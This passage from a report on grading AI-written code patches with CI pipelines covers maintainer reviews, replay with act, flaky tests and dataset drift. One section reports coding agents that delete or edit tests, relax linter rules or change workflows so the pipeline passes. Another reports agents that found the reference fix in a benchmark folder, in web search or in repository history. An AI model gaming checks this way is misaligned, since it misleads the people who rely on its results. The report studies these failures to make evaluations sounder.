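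If the finding holds for pull requests that pass the pipeline, a pass is weaker evidence that a patch is correct when it comes from an author whose patches are wrong more often to begin with.

The pipeline may be the only check that many agent-written changes get before merging. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

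### What maintainers say about passing patches

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told who had written what.

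The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the test-based scores, and about half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

The maintainers' main reasons were that some patches did not fix the issue, some broke other code, and some were too badly written to merge. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, was in code quality.

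This is strong evidence against relying on SWE-bench's tests, but weaker evidence against relying on a full pipeline. The patches applied to old versions of the projects, so METR could not keep the CI tools running, and the maintainers had no linter results. A full pipeline might have rejected some of the badly written patches automatically. It would also have run the tests that SWE-bench leaves out, which would have caught some of the damage to other code. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to the review.

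Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 repositories and spent over 40 hours on each. One of them compared it with other benchmarks: "Where others grade like a CI, FrontierCode grades like a tech lead."

FrontierCode still uses CI-style checks. A patch may have to build, pass the linter and pass the existing tests, but it may also have to meet further conditions:

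- It must pass tests of the new behaviour.
- The model's own tests must fail on the unfixed code.
- The patch may change only certain files, or only a limited number of lines.
- A language model reviews the code against written criteria, such as the project's usual style.

The maintainer decides which conditions are blockers, and a patch that fails even one of them scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

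One task, from a C++ project, is to write a helper function that prints warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same either way, so no test of the output could fail because of this. The maintainer still made it a blocker, because if someone later changed where the function prints, only the first line of the warning would move to the new place.

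Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode misclassifies patches 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere they apply the 81% only to false acceptances. Cognition is also measuring its own benchmark and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison. At 40 hours per task, maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours on the 150 tasks, whereas a benchmark can reuse a project's existing pipeline without having to write it.

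### Patches that change their own checks

A patch can also change the checks themselves, because the tests, the workflows and the settings of the linter and type checker are all files in the repository. When a pull request triggers a workflow, GitHub normally reads the workflow file from the code with the patch merged in, so a patch that edits the workflow is checked by the edited version. The patch might remove a failing test, relax a rule or reduce the set of jobs that run. Any of these changes can make the pipeline pass without improving the code.

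An agent told to make the pipeline pass may change a rule without intending to cheat, because it has concluded that the rule is out of date. Sometimes it will be right. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) treats it as known that agents satisfy checks by deleting or editing the code under test. In its experiments with the agent Claude Code, the project's rule files were read-only, and in one configuration the agent received feedback whenever it had removed a file that the pull request was supposed to add.

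Agents often change files in YAML, the format in which developers write workflows. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) studies 33,596 pull requests by agents, 8,031 of which changed a YAML file. That is an upper limit on the number that changed a pipeline, since projects use YAML for many other things.

Human reviewers don't reliably look harder when an AI agent changes a project's pipeline or server settings along with its code. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) compares such pull requests with agents' ordinary ones. In one dataset, 53.1% of the pull requests that also changed settings had an outside review, compared with 47.5% of the ordinary ones. In another, the share was lower when settings changed, at 36.2% compared with 52.5%.

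Banning all these edits would make some tasks in CI-Repair-Bench impossible. If a workflow names a runner that GitHub has retired, the right repair is to edit the workflow. If two packages conflict, someone has to change the list of dependencies. Muna and colleagues therefore allow changes to workflows, dependencies and settings. But the benchmark has no separate test of whether the jobs still check what they used to. Its scores may include some repairs that weakened a check, and the paper does not report how many.

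### Which files to restore before judging

A benchmark can prevent much of this by restoring its own copies of certain files before it runs the pipeline. Which files it should restore depends on the task.

| Files | When the task is to fix a reported bug | When the task is to repair a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Restore, then add the benchmark's tests | Restore, unless a faulty test caused the failure |
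| Tests the model wrote | Leave out of the verdict | Leave out of the verdict |
| Workflows | Restore | Allow edits, and compare which checks ran |
| Linter and type-checker settings | Restore | Allow edits only if the settings caused the failure |
| Dependency lists | Keep the model's version | Keep the model's version |

Restoring test files also keeps correct patches from being marked as failures. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly fixed a security bug in Fiber, a web framework for Go, and then improved a test in a file that the developers had also edited for their own fix. The developers' test changes conflicted with the agent's edits, so the benchmark recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of cases in one run of the full dataset. Before adding the developers' tests, the researchers now restore every file those tests will change.

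Some files don't fit the table. In many Python projects, `pyproject.toml` contains both the list of required packages and the linter's rules. If the benchmark restores the whole file, a patch that legitimately needs a new package fails, but if it keeps the model's version, the patch can switch off a rule. A benchmark could restore only the sections that configure the checks, or run the pipeline with both versions and have a person review any patch that passes with one and fails with the other.

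For pipeline repairs, it helps to compare the pipeline run on the model's patch with a run on the reference fix. If 412 tests run with the reference fix and 390 run with the model's patch, the missing 22 need an explanation. This comparison would not catch a test that still runs but no longer checks anything, so someone also has to read the changes to existing tests.

The benchmark must also protect its own files. An early version of Le and colleagues' system gave the agent access to a folder that also held the reference fix. The agent found it and produced an identical patch. Other agents found fixes through a web search or in the repository's history. These patches were correct, but they were not evidence of whether the model could have written them alone. Le and colleagues now remove the history, block web searches and keep the evaluation files where the agent can't read them. Epoch AI's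 *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that FrontierCode's current version gives zero to a run if the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

### How far better tests can close the gap

Supporters of automated verdicts can reply that most of these failures come from weak checks, which can be improved by adding tests that fail before the fix or by having a second model try to break each patch, as SwingArena does with its reviewer.

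One valid test that fails on the old code is enough to reject any empty patch. More testing also catches many patches that are wrong in other ways. In the study by Le and colleagues, the developers' tests rejected between a third and almost half of the patches that stopped the exploit. PatchDiff found suspicious behaviour in 215 accepted patches that had passed every developer test, and PatchGuru's checks reduced the share of undetected faults from 42% to 19%.

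Each of these methods still leaves some errors, and the new tests can themselves be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, all of which have tests for the requested change, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Investigating agents found that the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete solutions pass, while human engineers put this figure at 9.4%. Other tasks had tests that rejected correct work because they required details the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

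Using a second model that tries to break the patch raises a similar problem. The model can find a difference between the patch and the reference fix, but someone has to decide whether it matters. In the sample that Wang and colleagues examined, two experienced readers could not decide in two thirds of the cases. PatchGuru has a model review its own warnings before reporting them, but 38% of the reported warnings were still false alarms. A benchmark that failed every patch with such a warning would wrongly accept fewer patches but wrongly reject more.

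Cognition tries to reduce both kinds of error while it writes each task. The task's author first plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and looks for a bad patch that passes. The author then writes a good solution unlike the original and checks that it passes too. For tasks with many valid solutions, a language model adjusts the tests to the names and wording that a patch uses. This should keep good patches from failing over a function's name, but it also gives the model influence over the verdict, and the model could remove a difference that the test was right to detect.

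## How closely a container replay matches the real pipeline

Better tests help only if they run on a machine that behaves like the project's own. Xu and colleagues write that SwingArena's local runs preserve a project's exact logic, dependencies and toolchains. But nektos/act's *Introduction* says that although act sets up the environment variables and file system to match GitHub's, it is "not possible to make act completely compatible".

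A container replay can differ from the real pipeline and still be useful, as long as it passes and fails the same patches that GitHub would. A good patch can fail because the container lacks a tool, and a bad patch can pass because the replay leaves out a check. Running the reference fix first catches many of the errors caused by missing tools, but it doesn't reveal missing checks, because a correct fix passes with or without them.

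### What act reproduces, layer by layer

The table compares a standard hosted runner with act's default behaviour. Its sources are the nektos/act guide, Arch Linux's *act(1)* manual page and GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*.

| Layer | On GitHub | Under act |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow logic | A real event starts the workflows | Runs jobs in the right order, but simulates the event and ignores some job settings |
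| Action versions | Uses the version the workflow names | Same version, but runs it with the container's copy of Node.js |
| System packages | Many preinstalled tools | A few tools or nearly all of them, depending on the image |
| Kernel and virtual machine | A new virtual machine for each job | A container that shares the host computer's kernel |
| Operating system | Linux, Windows or macOS | Linux; other systems only on a computer that already runs them |
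| Services, such as a test database | Starts them beside the job | Depends on the version of act |
| Caches and stored files | GitHub keeps them between jobs | A local cache; passing files between jobs needs an extra setting |
| Secrets | The project's own, plus an automatic token | Only what the user supplies |
| Permissions | The workflow limits what the token can do | Ignores the limits |
| Network | Each virtual machine has its own | Shares the host's network |
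| Hardware | 4 processors and 16 GB of memory on Linux | Whatever the host has |

Some differences in workflow logic can change a verdict directly. Suppose a project tests its code on an unreleased version of Python and marks that job with `continue-on-error` because it expects occasional failures. On GitHub, the workflow still passes if that job fails. But act ignores `continue-on-error` on a whole job, so a patch that fails only this job can make the local run fail. Because act also ignores a job's time limit, the benchmark needs its own timer in case a patch causes an endless loop.

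By default, act simulates a push. To judge a patch as a pull request, a benchmark has to request that event and supply details such as the branch names in a file. Act also sets a special variable that developers can use to skip a step when the workflow runs under act. They use it for steps such as posting a chat message, but a check skipped this way can't reject a patch.

By default, act copies the local files into the container instead of running `actions/checkout`, which normally fetches only the latest commit. A patch that makes the build work out its version number from older commits could therefore pass locally but fail on GitHub. An option makes act run the real checkout.

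Some users of act change the workflows before running them. *CWM* (2025), a paper about an open-weight coding model, describes a pipeline that makes workflows continue after errors and saves the container once the environment is ready. This is a sensible way to collect working environments but would be a poor way to judge patches, because a failed step may not stop the run.

### System software and the machine underneath

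The act maintainers offer images in three sizes and call the default ones "intentionally incomplete". The smallest replaces GitHub's Ubuntu system with a slim Debian image that contains Node.js 16, so an action written for a newer Node.js may not run. Developers at Pigweed, a Google project for embedded software, chose a different image and note in their act settings that the default "does not include enough".

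The largest image is a copy of a hosted runner's file system. According to a copy of the images' README on git.ipng.ch, its maintainers refresh it weekly, and it takes up about 60 GB unpacked. Even this image can have the wrong Ubuntu version. The same README lists `full-latest` as another name for the Ubuntu 22.04 image and describes the 24.04 image as a beta, whereas GitHub's `ubuntu-latest` now means 24.04.

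The difference matters for a project that uses the statistics language R. *Detection of Performance Changes in MooBench Results Using Nyrkiö on GitHub Actions* (2025) reports that GitHub included R in its 22.04 image but not in 24.04, so the developers had to install it themselves. An AI-written patch that called R without installing it could pass in the older local image and fail on GitHub. The maintainers may have updated the tag since then.

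Even with a complete file system, a container lacks some features of a virtual machine. Docker containers can't run systemd, the program that starts background services on most Linux systems, so a job that tests whether a service starts may fail regardless of the patch. GitHub's Linux runners also support hardware acceleration for the Android emulator, which a container can use only if the host has it and someone gives the container access. GitHub's smallest runner, `ubuntu-slim`, is an exception because GitHub runs its jobs in a container.

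When a benchmark tests several patches at once on the host's network, their test suites can conflict. If two suites each start a web server on port 8000, the second can't use the port and its tests fail. On GitHub, the two jobs would run on separate machines. Pigweed recommends giving act a separate network, which avoids the conflict.

Some jobs need an account with an outside service. GitHub can issue a short-lived identity token that lets a job sign in to a cloud provider, but act doesn't provide the address from which the job would request it. The user can replace other secrets with dummy values if the tests only check that a value exists. GitHub also normally creates a token for each job, but with act the user has to supply a personal one. Because act ignores the workflow's permission limits, a job that could only read the repository on GitHub may be able to change it.

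Support for services in act has changed over time. nektos/act's *Unsupported functionality*, apparently an older list, lists services and repository variables as missing, but the current guide no longer lists them. Two groups that both report using act may therefore have run different parts of the same workflow.

### Twelve jobs and a replay of one

Suppose the date parser's developers support three operating systems (Ubuntu, Windows and macOS) and four Python versions (3.11 to 3.14). The matrix then has twelve jobs. A benchmark that keeps only Ubuntu with Python 3.13 runs one of them.

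A user asks for French dates, and a model writes a patch that reads the month names from a text file without specifying the file's encoding. The file is in UTF-8, which Python assumes by default on Linux and macOS. On Windows, the Python versions in this pipeline normally assume an older encoding, so they read "août" as "aoÃ»t" and the parser rejects every date in August. All four Windows jobs fail, but the replay doesn't catch the bug because it runs only one job, in a Linux container.

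The patch might also contain a formatted string with an expression that uses the same quotation marks as the string itself. Python has allowed this only since version 3.12, so the three Python 3.11 jobs fail before they test anything. One of those is a Windows job that already fails because of the encoding, so six of the twelve jobs fail in total, while the replay passes.

Running all four Ubuntu jobs would catch the Python 3.11 error but not the encoding error. According to modflow-devtools' *Testing CI workflows locally*, act skips matrix entries for Windows and macOS. GitHub's merge rules count a skipped job as a pass, so a benchmark that copied those rules could report a passing pipeline after running only a third of its jobs. The benchmark should report how many of the original jobs ran. It can also run act directly on a Windows or macOS computer, but the jobs then run outside a container,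 so one patch can alter the machine used to test the next.

Tests often give different results in different environments. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) ran the tests of 116 popular GitHub projects on three operating systems with three versions of Node.js, ten times in each combination. In 65 projects, the environment caused a failure in at least one combination. The operating system alone was responsible in 28 projects, the Node.js version alone in five, and the two together in 16. Most of the other cases involved a web browser.

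Most of the failures caused by the operating system alone were on Windows. One project's test expected file paths with forward slashes, but Windows returned backslashes. Another project's test depended on the exact wording of an error message, which changed between Node.js versions.

These numbers show that, at least for JavaScript, the result of one Linux job is a poor predictor of the results of the other jobs in a matrix. They don't show how many faulty patches a one-job replay would accept, because Hashemi and colleagues tested existing code, sometimes on systems that its developers may never have intended to support.

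### When a local pass fails on GitHub

Developers have a similar problem when their own computers differ from the CI service. *DynaCI* (Ditty, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) approaches it from the opposite direction to `act`. Its tool watches a developer's build and test commands run locally, records the packages and environment variables they use, and writes a GitHub workflow meant to do the same work.

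For each of 50 popular Python projects, researchers built a local environment in a container by following the developers' instructions, then generated a workflow and ran it on GitHub. They repaired the generated workflow until its log matched that of the project's real workflow.

When the tool simply copied what it had observed, 39 of the 50 workflows needed repairs. The most common cause, in 35 cases, was a system package that the hosted runner could not find under the same name or in its usual package sources. Five workflows had an unsuitable Python version, and three had an environment variable that caused trouble. After GPT-4o-mini had revised the workflows with information about GitHub's runner, 22 still needed repairs. Some of these errors came from the model itself, which had removed or altered commands. (The paper's categories account for only 18 of the 22.)

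A single environment variable can change how a pipeline behaves. In the documentation tool MkDocs, a local environment variable set the build date to 1970. The build worked locally but failed on GitHub, where it could not handle dates before 1980. In the video downloader yt-dlp, copying the local variable `NO_PROXY` stopped network traffic from going through GitHub's proxy servers.

Ditty and colleagues did not test act, and their failure rates partly reflect how their tool writes workflows. A benchmark that uses act starts from the real workflow, so it should avoid many of these errors. The same mismatches can still occur if the local image has different packages or the host passes its own settings into the container. Real laptops may also differ from GitHub more than these containers did, because developers accumulate software that isn't listed in any instructions.

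In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, software developer Dan Holloran (2026) describes coding agents that reported success before CI failed their changes. In one batch, two of seven pull requests failed a check for duplicated and overly complex code, because the agents had run the ordinary linter instead of the stricter command in the workflow. In another case, all 3,933 tests passed with Node.js 24 on the local machine, but one failed twice in CI with version 26.

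Replaying the workflow with act would have fixed the first problem, because act takes the command from the workflow file. It would probably also have fixed the second if the workflow selects the Node.js version. But Holloran describes a faulty import that only a trial deployment by Netlify, a web-hosting company, detected. Netlify builds the site on its own service and reports the result to GitHub. A tool that replays only GitHub Actions workflows can't reproduce that check, even though a maintainer would see the failure on the pull request.

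### How often the verdicts agree

No published study appears to have run the same model-written patches through both act and GitHub and compared the results of the whole pipeline, though three studies come close.

*ComBench*, the collection of compilation errors from four C and C++ projects, is the most relevant. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues had 262 cases in which a job had failed on GitHub and a later change by the developers had passed. They replayed the failing job with act, applied the part of the developers' change that concerned the error, and ran the job again. Both results matched those on GitHub in 200 cases, or 76%.

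| Project | Cases from GitHub | Reproduced with act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 19 | 19 (100%) |
| LLVM | 115 | 105 (91%) |
| RocksDB | 86 | 64 (74%) |
| Bitcoin | 42 | 12 (29%) |

The large differences between projects suggest that an average rate for act is a poor guide to any particular repository. The 76% is also hard to interpret as a measure of accuracy. Li and colleagues first installed missing packages for each project, which makes the rate higher than act would achieve alone. But they tested a reduced version of each fix, so some of the 62 losses may have occurred because the reduction removed something necessary. They also checked only whether the code compiled, and compiling depends less on services, networks and timing than running tests does.

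Fu, Ermedahl and colleagues (2026) built a replay tool, PhantomRun, for *Where did we fail?* and tried it on 4,628 failed builds from four projects for embedded devices. The tool converts the CI configuration into a container and a script, and runs only the compilation stage. It produced a result for 91.8% of the builds. They compared a sample of 50 with the original logs and found the same outcome in 49 and the same pattern of error messages in 47.

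The match on 49 out of 50 builds is weak evidence on its own, since all the original builds had failed and a broken container in which nothing compiled would have matched all 50. The matching error messages are better evidence, because a broken container would normally produce different ones. But the sample contains no successful builds, so it can't show how often a container rejects code that GitHub accepts.

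In the third study, *ActionsRemaker*, Zhu and colleagues reproduced 72.2% of their pairs of failing and passing jobs. They considered `act` unsuitable because it was designed to run new jobs, not to reproduce old ones.

A direct test of act would be fairly simple. Researchers would choose repositories at random from those with working pipelines, including ones that act can't fully run. For each repository, they would collect the unpatched code, the reference fix, and patches from several models. They would run every version on GitHub and with act on the same day, so packages had little time to change, and repeat each run several times to identify flaky checks. They would then compare the results job by job and count the jobs act could not run.

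They would also need to report separately how many patches pass only on GitHub and how many pass only in act. Suppose GitHub passes 400 of 1,000 patches, and act passes 370 of those and 30 of the other 600. Both methods then give the model a score of 40%. Comparing only the scores would miss that the methods disagree on 60 patches and that 7.5% of the patches act passes would fail on GitHub.

For each disagreement, the researchers could then change one layer at a time, for example by using the full image, a separate network or a virtual machine, to see which improvements are worth making. Including many repositories would matter more than including many patches, since patches to the same project will often fail for the same reason.

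### Projects that drop out

A benchmark can score models only on tasks it can run, and those tasks come disproportionately from projects that are easy to replay. Ditty and colleagues cite an estimate that 64.6% of GitHub Actions jobs use Ubuntu runners. Most of the other jobs can't run in act's containers, so a benchmark that relies on act excludes them from the start.

The need for secrets or Docker rules out more projects. Zhu and colleagues selected 75 Java repositories, but 19 had no usable pair of jobs after the team excluded missing logs, unsupported operating systems and actions that need secrets or start Docker. Excluding Docker matters because many projects publish their software as container images. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) describes Docker's action for building these images as widely used. Of the 67 repositories in the final experiment, 24 yielded no reproducible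 pair. GitBug-Actions got no test results from more than half of the Go repositories it tried.

A benchmark can miss whole areas of software because their pipelines need special equipment. In the embedded projects that Fu and colleagues studied, missing hardware caused 34% of the 380 failed replays, and proprietary compilers that the team could not obtain caused another 19%. Other projects need graphics processors or large Macs, which organisations can rent from GitHub. GitHub's *Machine sizes for larger runners* lists a Mac with 12 processors and 30 GB of memory, and an NVIDIA system image for graphics processors. A benchmark that runs Linux containers on ordinary servers will therefore contain few tasks about iPhone apps or code for graphics processors.

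The missing tasks could make models look better or worse, depending on how models would perform on them. *ComBench* allows a rough estimate. Bitcoin supplied 16% of the cases from GitHub but only 6% of the final benchmark. GPT-5's patches were correct for 3 of the 12 remaining Bitcoin cases, compared with 48 of 105 for LLVM. If each project's lost cases were as difficult as its remaining ones, including them would have lowered GPT-5's overall score from 41% to about 39%.

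That is a small bias, but the assumption behind it is doubtful, because a build that is hard to reproduce may also be hard to repair for the same reasons. The estimate also covers only the last step of the selection, so it leaves out projects that Li and colleagues never considered. Benchmark developers can show the problem by reporting how many repositories they started with, how many they lost at each step and why. Without those numbers, a score of 60% applies only to projects that run in the benchmark's containers.

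### The cost of running everything

Suppose each of the date parser's twelve jobs takes five minutes, mostly spent installing packages, building the library and running all the tests. One patch then uses an hour of machine time. SWE-bench's method runs only selected tests in a prepared image, which might take 20 seconds. For 500 patches, the full matrix needs 500 machine-hours, while the selected tests need less than three.

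On GitHub, the twelve jobs can run at the same time, so the result could arrive in about five minutes if enough runners are available. Standard GitHub runners are free for public repositories, but an account's plan limits how many jobs can run at once. Projects with private repositories pay for running time beyond their free allowance.

A local replay runs on the benchmark's own computers. If each job gets 16 GB of memory, as it would on GitHub, a computer with 16 GB can run only one job at a time. The four Ubuntu jobs then take 20 minutes per patch, or about a week for 500 patches, and the replay still leaves out the Windows and macOS jobs. Adding computers shortens the wait, but each needs its own copy of the image, which may take up 60 GB.

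The electricity is a minor expense by comparison. By the estimates for GitHub's processors in *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* by Saavedra and colleagues, 500 hours on four fully loaded virtual processors would use about 4 kilowatt-hours. Memory, storage, cooling and hardware manufacture add to the environmental impact, but machine time and waiting are likely to limit a benchmark first.

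A benchmark can save machine time by running the selected tests first and sending only the patches that pass to the full pipeline. If 200 of the 500 patches pass, the full matrix needs 200 machine-hours instead of 500. A patch that fails a required test would fail the full run anyway, provided the test is valid and gives stable results. The builders could use some of the saved time to run the passing patches on GitHub's Windows and macOS machines, which would cover the jobs that act leaves out.

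## Whether the same patch gets the same verdict twice

Most benchmarks run each patch once and record the result, on the assumption that a second run would give the same result. Flaky checks and drift can both change it. A flaky check can pass or fail on identical code within the same hour, because a test times out, two threads collide or a connection drops. Drift happens more slowly, when a new version of a package comes out, GitHub upgrades a runner or a website closes, and it can make a patch that passed in January fail every time in July. Repeating a run straight away can expose a flaky check but not drift. Comparing a new result with an old log can expose drift, although a single mismatch may only mean that a check is flaky.

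Scores also vary because models write different patches each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. A model's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they counted. The rest of this section covers results that change while the patch stays the same.

### How often a rerun changes the result

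Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected about 4.9 million workflow runs from 1,960 Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. GitHub lets developers rerun a workflow on the same code, so a job that fails in one attempt and succeeds in another is flaky. They excluded runs that had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval, which left 52,610 runs that developers had repeated. In 35,634 of these (68%), the result of at least one job changed. Just over half of the projects had at least one such run.

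Developers mostly repeat runs that look suspicious, so 68% is far above the rate for CI in general. The flaky runs make up 0.7% of all runs, but that is a minimum, because developers never repeated most of the others.

Flaky tests caused 65% of the flaky failures, network problems 16%, and trouble finding or downloading packages 6%. Even linters and similar tools occasionally failed at random, for instance because they had to download something first. A benchmark that runs selected tests in an offline container avoids most of the network failures, whereas a full pipeline on GitHub is exposed to all of them.

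### What small failure rates add up to

A pipeline passes only if every required check passes, so small failure rates accumulate. If *n* independent checks each fail spuriously with probability *f*, a correct patch fails with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If ten independent checks each fail a correct patch 1% of the time, the pipeline rejects that patch 9.6% of the time. With 22 checks, the number of jobs in Pipenv's pipeline, the rate is 20%. Real checks are not fully independent, since one network outage can stop several jobs at once, so the actual rate is somewhat lower. Still, Xu and colleagues attributed 19 of the 100 SwingArena failures they examined to unstable tests.

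Benchmark builders usually look for flaky tasks by running the reference fix several times. BugSwarm and GitBug-Actions both used five runs. But a test that fails in 5% of runs has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing all five. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a builder needs 59 runs, or 299 if the test fails only 1% of the time.

In *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard*, Krafczyk and Schmid (2026) show that such rare failures occur in Defects4J, a well-known dataset of 835 Java bugs. They ran their checks on every bug 20 times, with one to 25 bugs running in parallel, and found 23 flaky bugs. Nine of these failed in 18 or 19 of the 20 runs, so they were easy to notice. Most of the other flaky bugs from the same project, a mathematics library, failed only once. One bug in the dataset looked stable until the thirteenth run.

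The 20 runs probably missed some bugs with unstable checks, since a bug whose checks fail 5% of the time still passes all 20 runs 36% of the time. Krafczyk and Schmid also found one of the unstable tests unchanged in many other versions of the mathematics library, all of which happened to pass every time.

For another 126 bugs, at least one test gave a different result in the full suite than when it ran alone with a tool that records which code it uses. A common reason is that a test relies on a file or setting that an earlier test left behind. A benchmark that runs only selected tests can therefore reach a different verdict than the project's pipeline, even if both verdicts are repeatable.

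### Retrying until green

Developers often deal with a flaky failure by rerunning the job until it passes. A benchmark can do the same and accept a patch if any of *k* runs passes. If a patch passes a single run with probability *q*, the benchmark accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Each retry makes the benchmark more likely to accept faulty patches as well as correct ones.

The table compares four rules for two patches to the date parser. The correct patch is run through the ten checks described above and passes 90.4% of runs. The faulty patch stores parsed dates in memory shared by several threads, which sometimes overwrite each other's results. A test catches this often enough that the patch passes only 30% of runs.

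| Rule | Correct patch rejected | Faulty patch accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 9.6% | 30% |
| At least one of three runs passes | 0.1% | 66% |
| At least two of three runs pass | 2.6% | 22% |
| All three runs pass | 26% | 2.7% |

In this example, retrying until green almost eliminates false rejections but more than doubles false acceptances. The majority rule reduces both kinds of error, but only because the faulty patch fails more often than it passes. If the faulty patch passed 80% of single runs, the majority rule would accept it 90% of the time.

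Retries also leave some flaky failures undetected. In 10,406 of the flaky runs that Ge and Zhang studied, the result changed only after more than one rerun, and in extreme cases it took 20. They also read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed ten automated reruns in a row, and concluded that four were flaky.

Repeating the suspicious test on both the patch and the reference fix gives more evidence about whether the patch is at fault. If the test fails in three of 20 runs with the patch and in none of 20 with the reference fix, the difference may still be due to chance. If the test were equally flaky with both, all three failures would occur with the patch 12% of the time. With six failures instead of three, that figure drops to 1%.

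### Tests that depend on the machine

Some tests give the same result every time on one machine and a different result on another. Hashemi and colleagues found failures caused by the environment in 65 of the 116 JavaScript projects they tested. Only five projects had failures with other causes, such as a slow database. In 39 of the 65, the problem affected the whole project, often before any test had started. In 28, including two of those 39, it affected particular tests, 1,355 in total. Browsers contributed to failures in 17 projects. The web library axios, for example, failed on macOS because Firefox was not installed on the runner.

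In 77% of the affected projects, the failure appeared in the first run after the researchers changed the environment. Repeating a run on the original machine would not have revealed it. Such a failure becomes drift when someone upgrades the machine. One test passed with Node.js 18 but failed with versions 20 and 22, which read source files more strictly. If a workflow is set to use the newest Node.js, an upgrade like this makes it suddenly reject every patch.

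Hashemi and colleagues wrote a tool that lets developers mark where a test is known to fail, then skips the test there and reports why. In the seven projects where they could evaluate it, the tool skipped all the known failures and no other tests. A benchmark could use it to keep known failures out of its verdicts, but a test skipped on Windows can't catch a patch that breaks the program there.

Speed measurements are especially sensitive to the machine. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports replaying 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. On some machines, certain tasks no longer showed a reliable speedup, although the program still ran.

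### How bug datasets decay

Drift can make most of a dataset unusable within a few years. In *On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets*, Zhu and Rubio-González (2023) reran five collections of Java bugs in July 2022 and counted how many bugs still behaved as their collection's rules require.

| Dataset | Bugs | Still reproducible | Protection against drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 864 | 96.9% | Own server with many of the packages |
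| BugSwarm | 1,795 | 69.0% | A Docker image for each bug |
| Bears | 251 | 54.6% | None |
| GrowingBugs | 570 | 29.8% | Defects4J's server, without the packages for its new bugs |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 26.6% | None |

People built Defects4J by hand over eight years, while programs collected the other four datasets. GrowingBugs was only 15 months old, so age alone doesn't explain the differences.

The percentages also depend on which results have to match. When Krafczyk and Schmid compiled the Defects4J bugs outside the dataset's own tools and required consistent results from every test, only 78% of the bugs met that standard.

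In the BugSwarm dataset, at least, whole-pipeline verdicts became unreproducible faster than test verdicts. The test results still matched the old logs for 77.3% of the bugs, but the share fell to 69.0% when the overall result of the CI job also had to match. In the 148 cases that make up the difference, the tests still behaved correctly but a later CI step failed.

Zhu and Rubio-González also reran BugSwarm 36 times over 13 months, on average once every 12 days. Every bug had its own image, yet 62.6% of them broke at least once because the jobs still downloaded packages when they ran. A typical round had 14 new failures, but one had 379. The most common cause, affecting 730 bugs, was that servers had stopped accepting an old encryption protocol. Another 679 broke because private archives of Ubuntu packages had closed. Ten simple repairs, such as changing a web address, covered 94% of the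 bugs that broke.

### Rebuilding an image and keeping one

A benchmark can publish either a finished *Docker image* or a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building one. Images built from the same Dockerfile at different times often differ. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* repeated 5,298 image builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. The repeat builds ran less than two years later, each in a new virtual machine, and only 3,836 (72%) still worked.

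The researchers could compare the package lists of the old and new images in 1,096 cases. Every package had the same version in only 70 of these. In half of the cases, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. The new image had gained or lost at least one package in 523 cases.

Following common advice for writing Dockerfiles, such as pinning packages to exact versions, made only a small difference. It explained about 5% of the variation in whether a Dockerfile still built and 12% of the variation in how many packages changed. One likely reason is that developers often pin the packages they list but not the packages those install in turn. A pinned version can also disappear from its archive, which breaks a build that would otherwise have installed a newer version. Docker's official images did better, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building.

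Storing the finished image avoids rebuilding it, but someone has to keep it available. The researchers identified where workflows had uploaded 3,620 of the original images, and 2,079 of those were no longer available. Most came from ordinary software projects, which routinely delete old images. Benchmark builders have more reason to keep theirs, but they still need copies on more than one host.

### Grading old patches again

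A more direct test is to judge the same AI-written patches again and compare the verdicts. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with patches from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The study repeated 1,929 of the agent's SWE-bench evaluations six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

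Only two evaluations, both of the same task, gave different results from run to run. This suggests that selected tests in stored containers can be very stable, even on a slow machine. But the tasks came from only three repositories, so tests from other projects may be less stable.

Drift was more common. In 23 evaluations (1.2%), all six runs gave a different verdict from the archived one. Seven of these verdicts changed because someone had revised the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the offline containers could not reach. The researchers could not explain the other seven differences, which disappeared when they repeated the evaluations on a second computer. Rebuilding the images changed 16 verdicts (0.8%).

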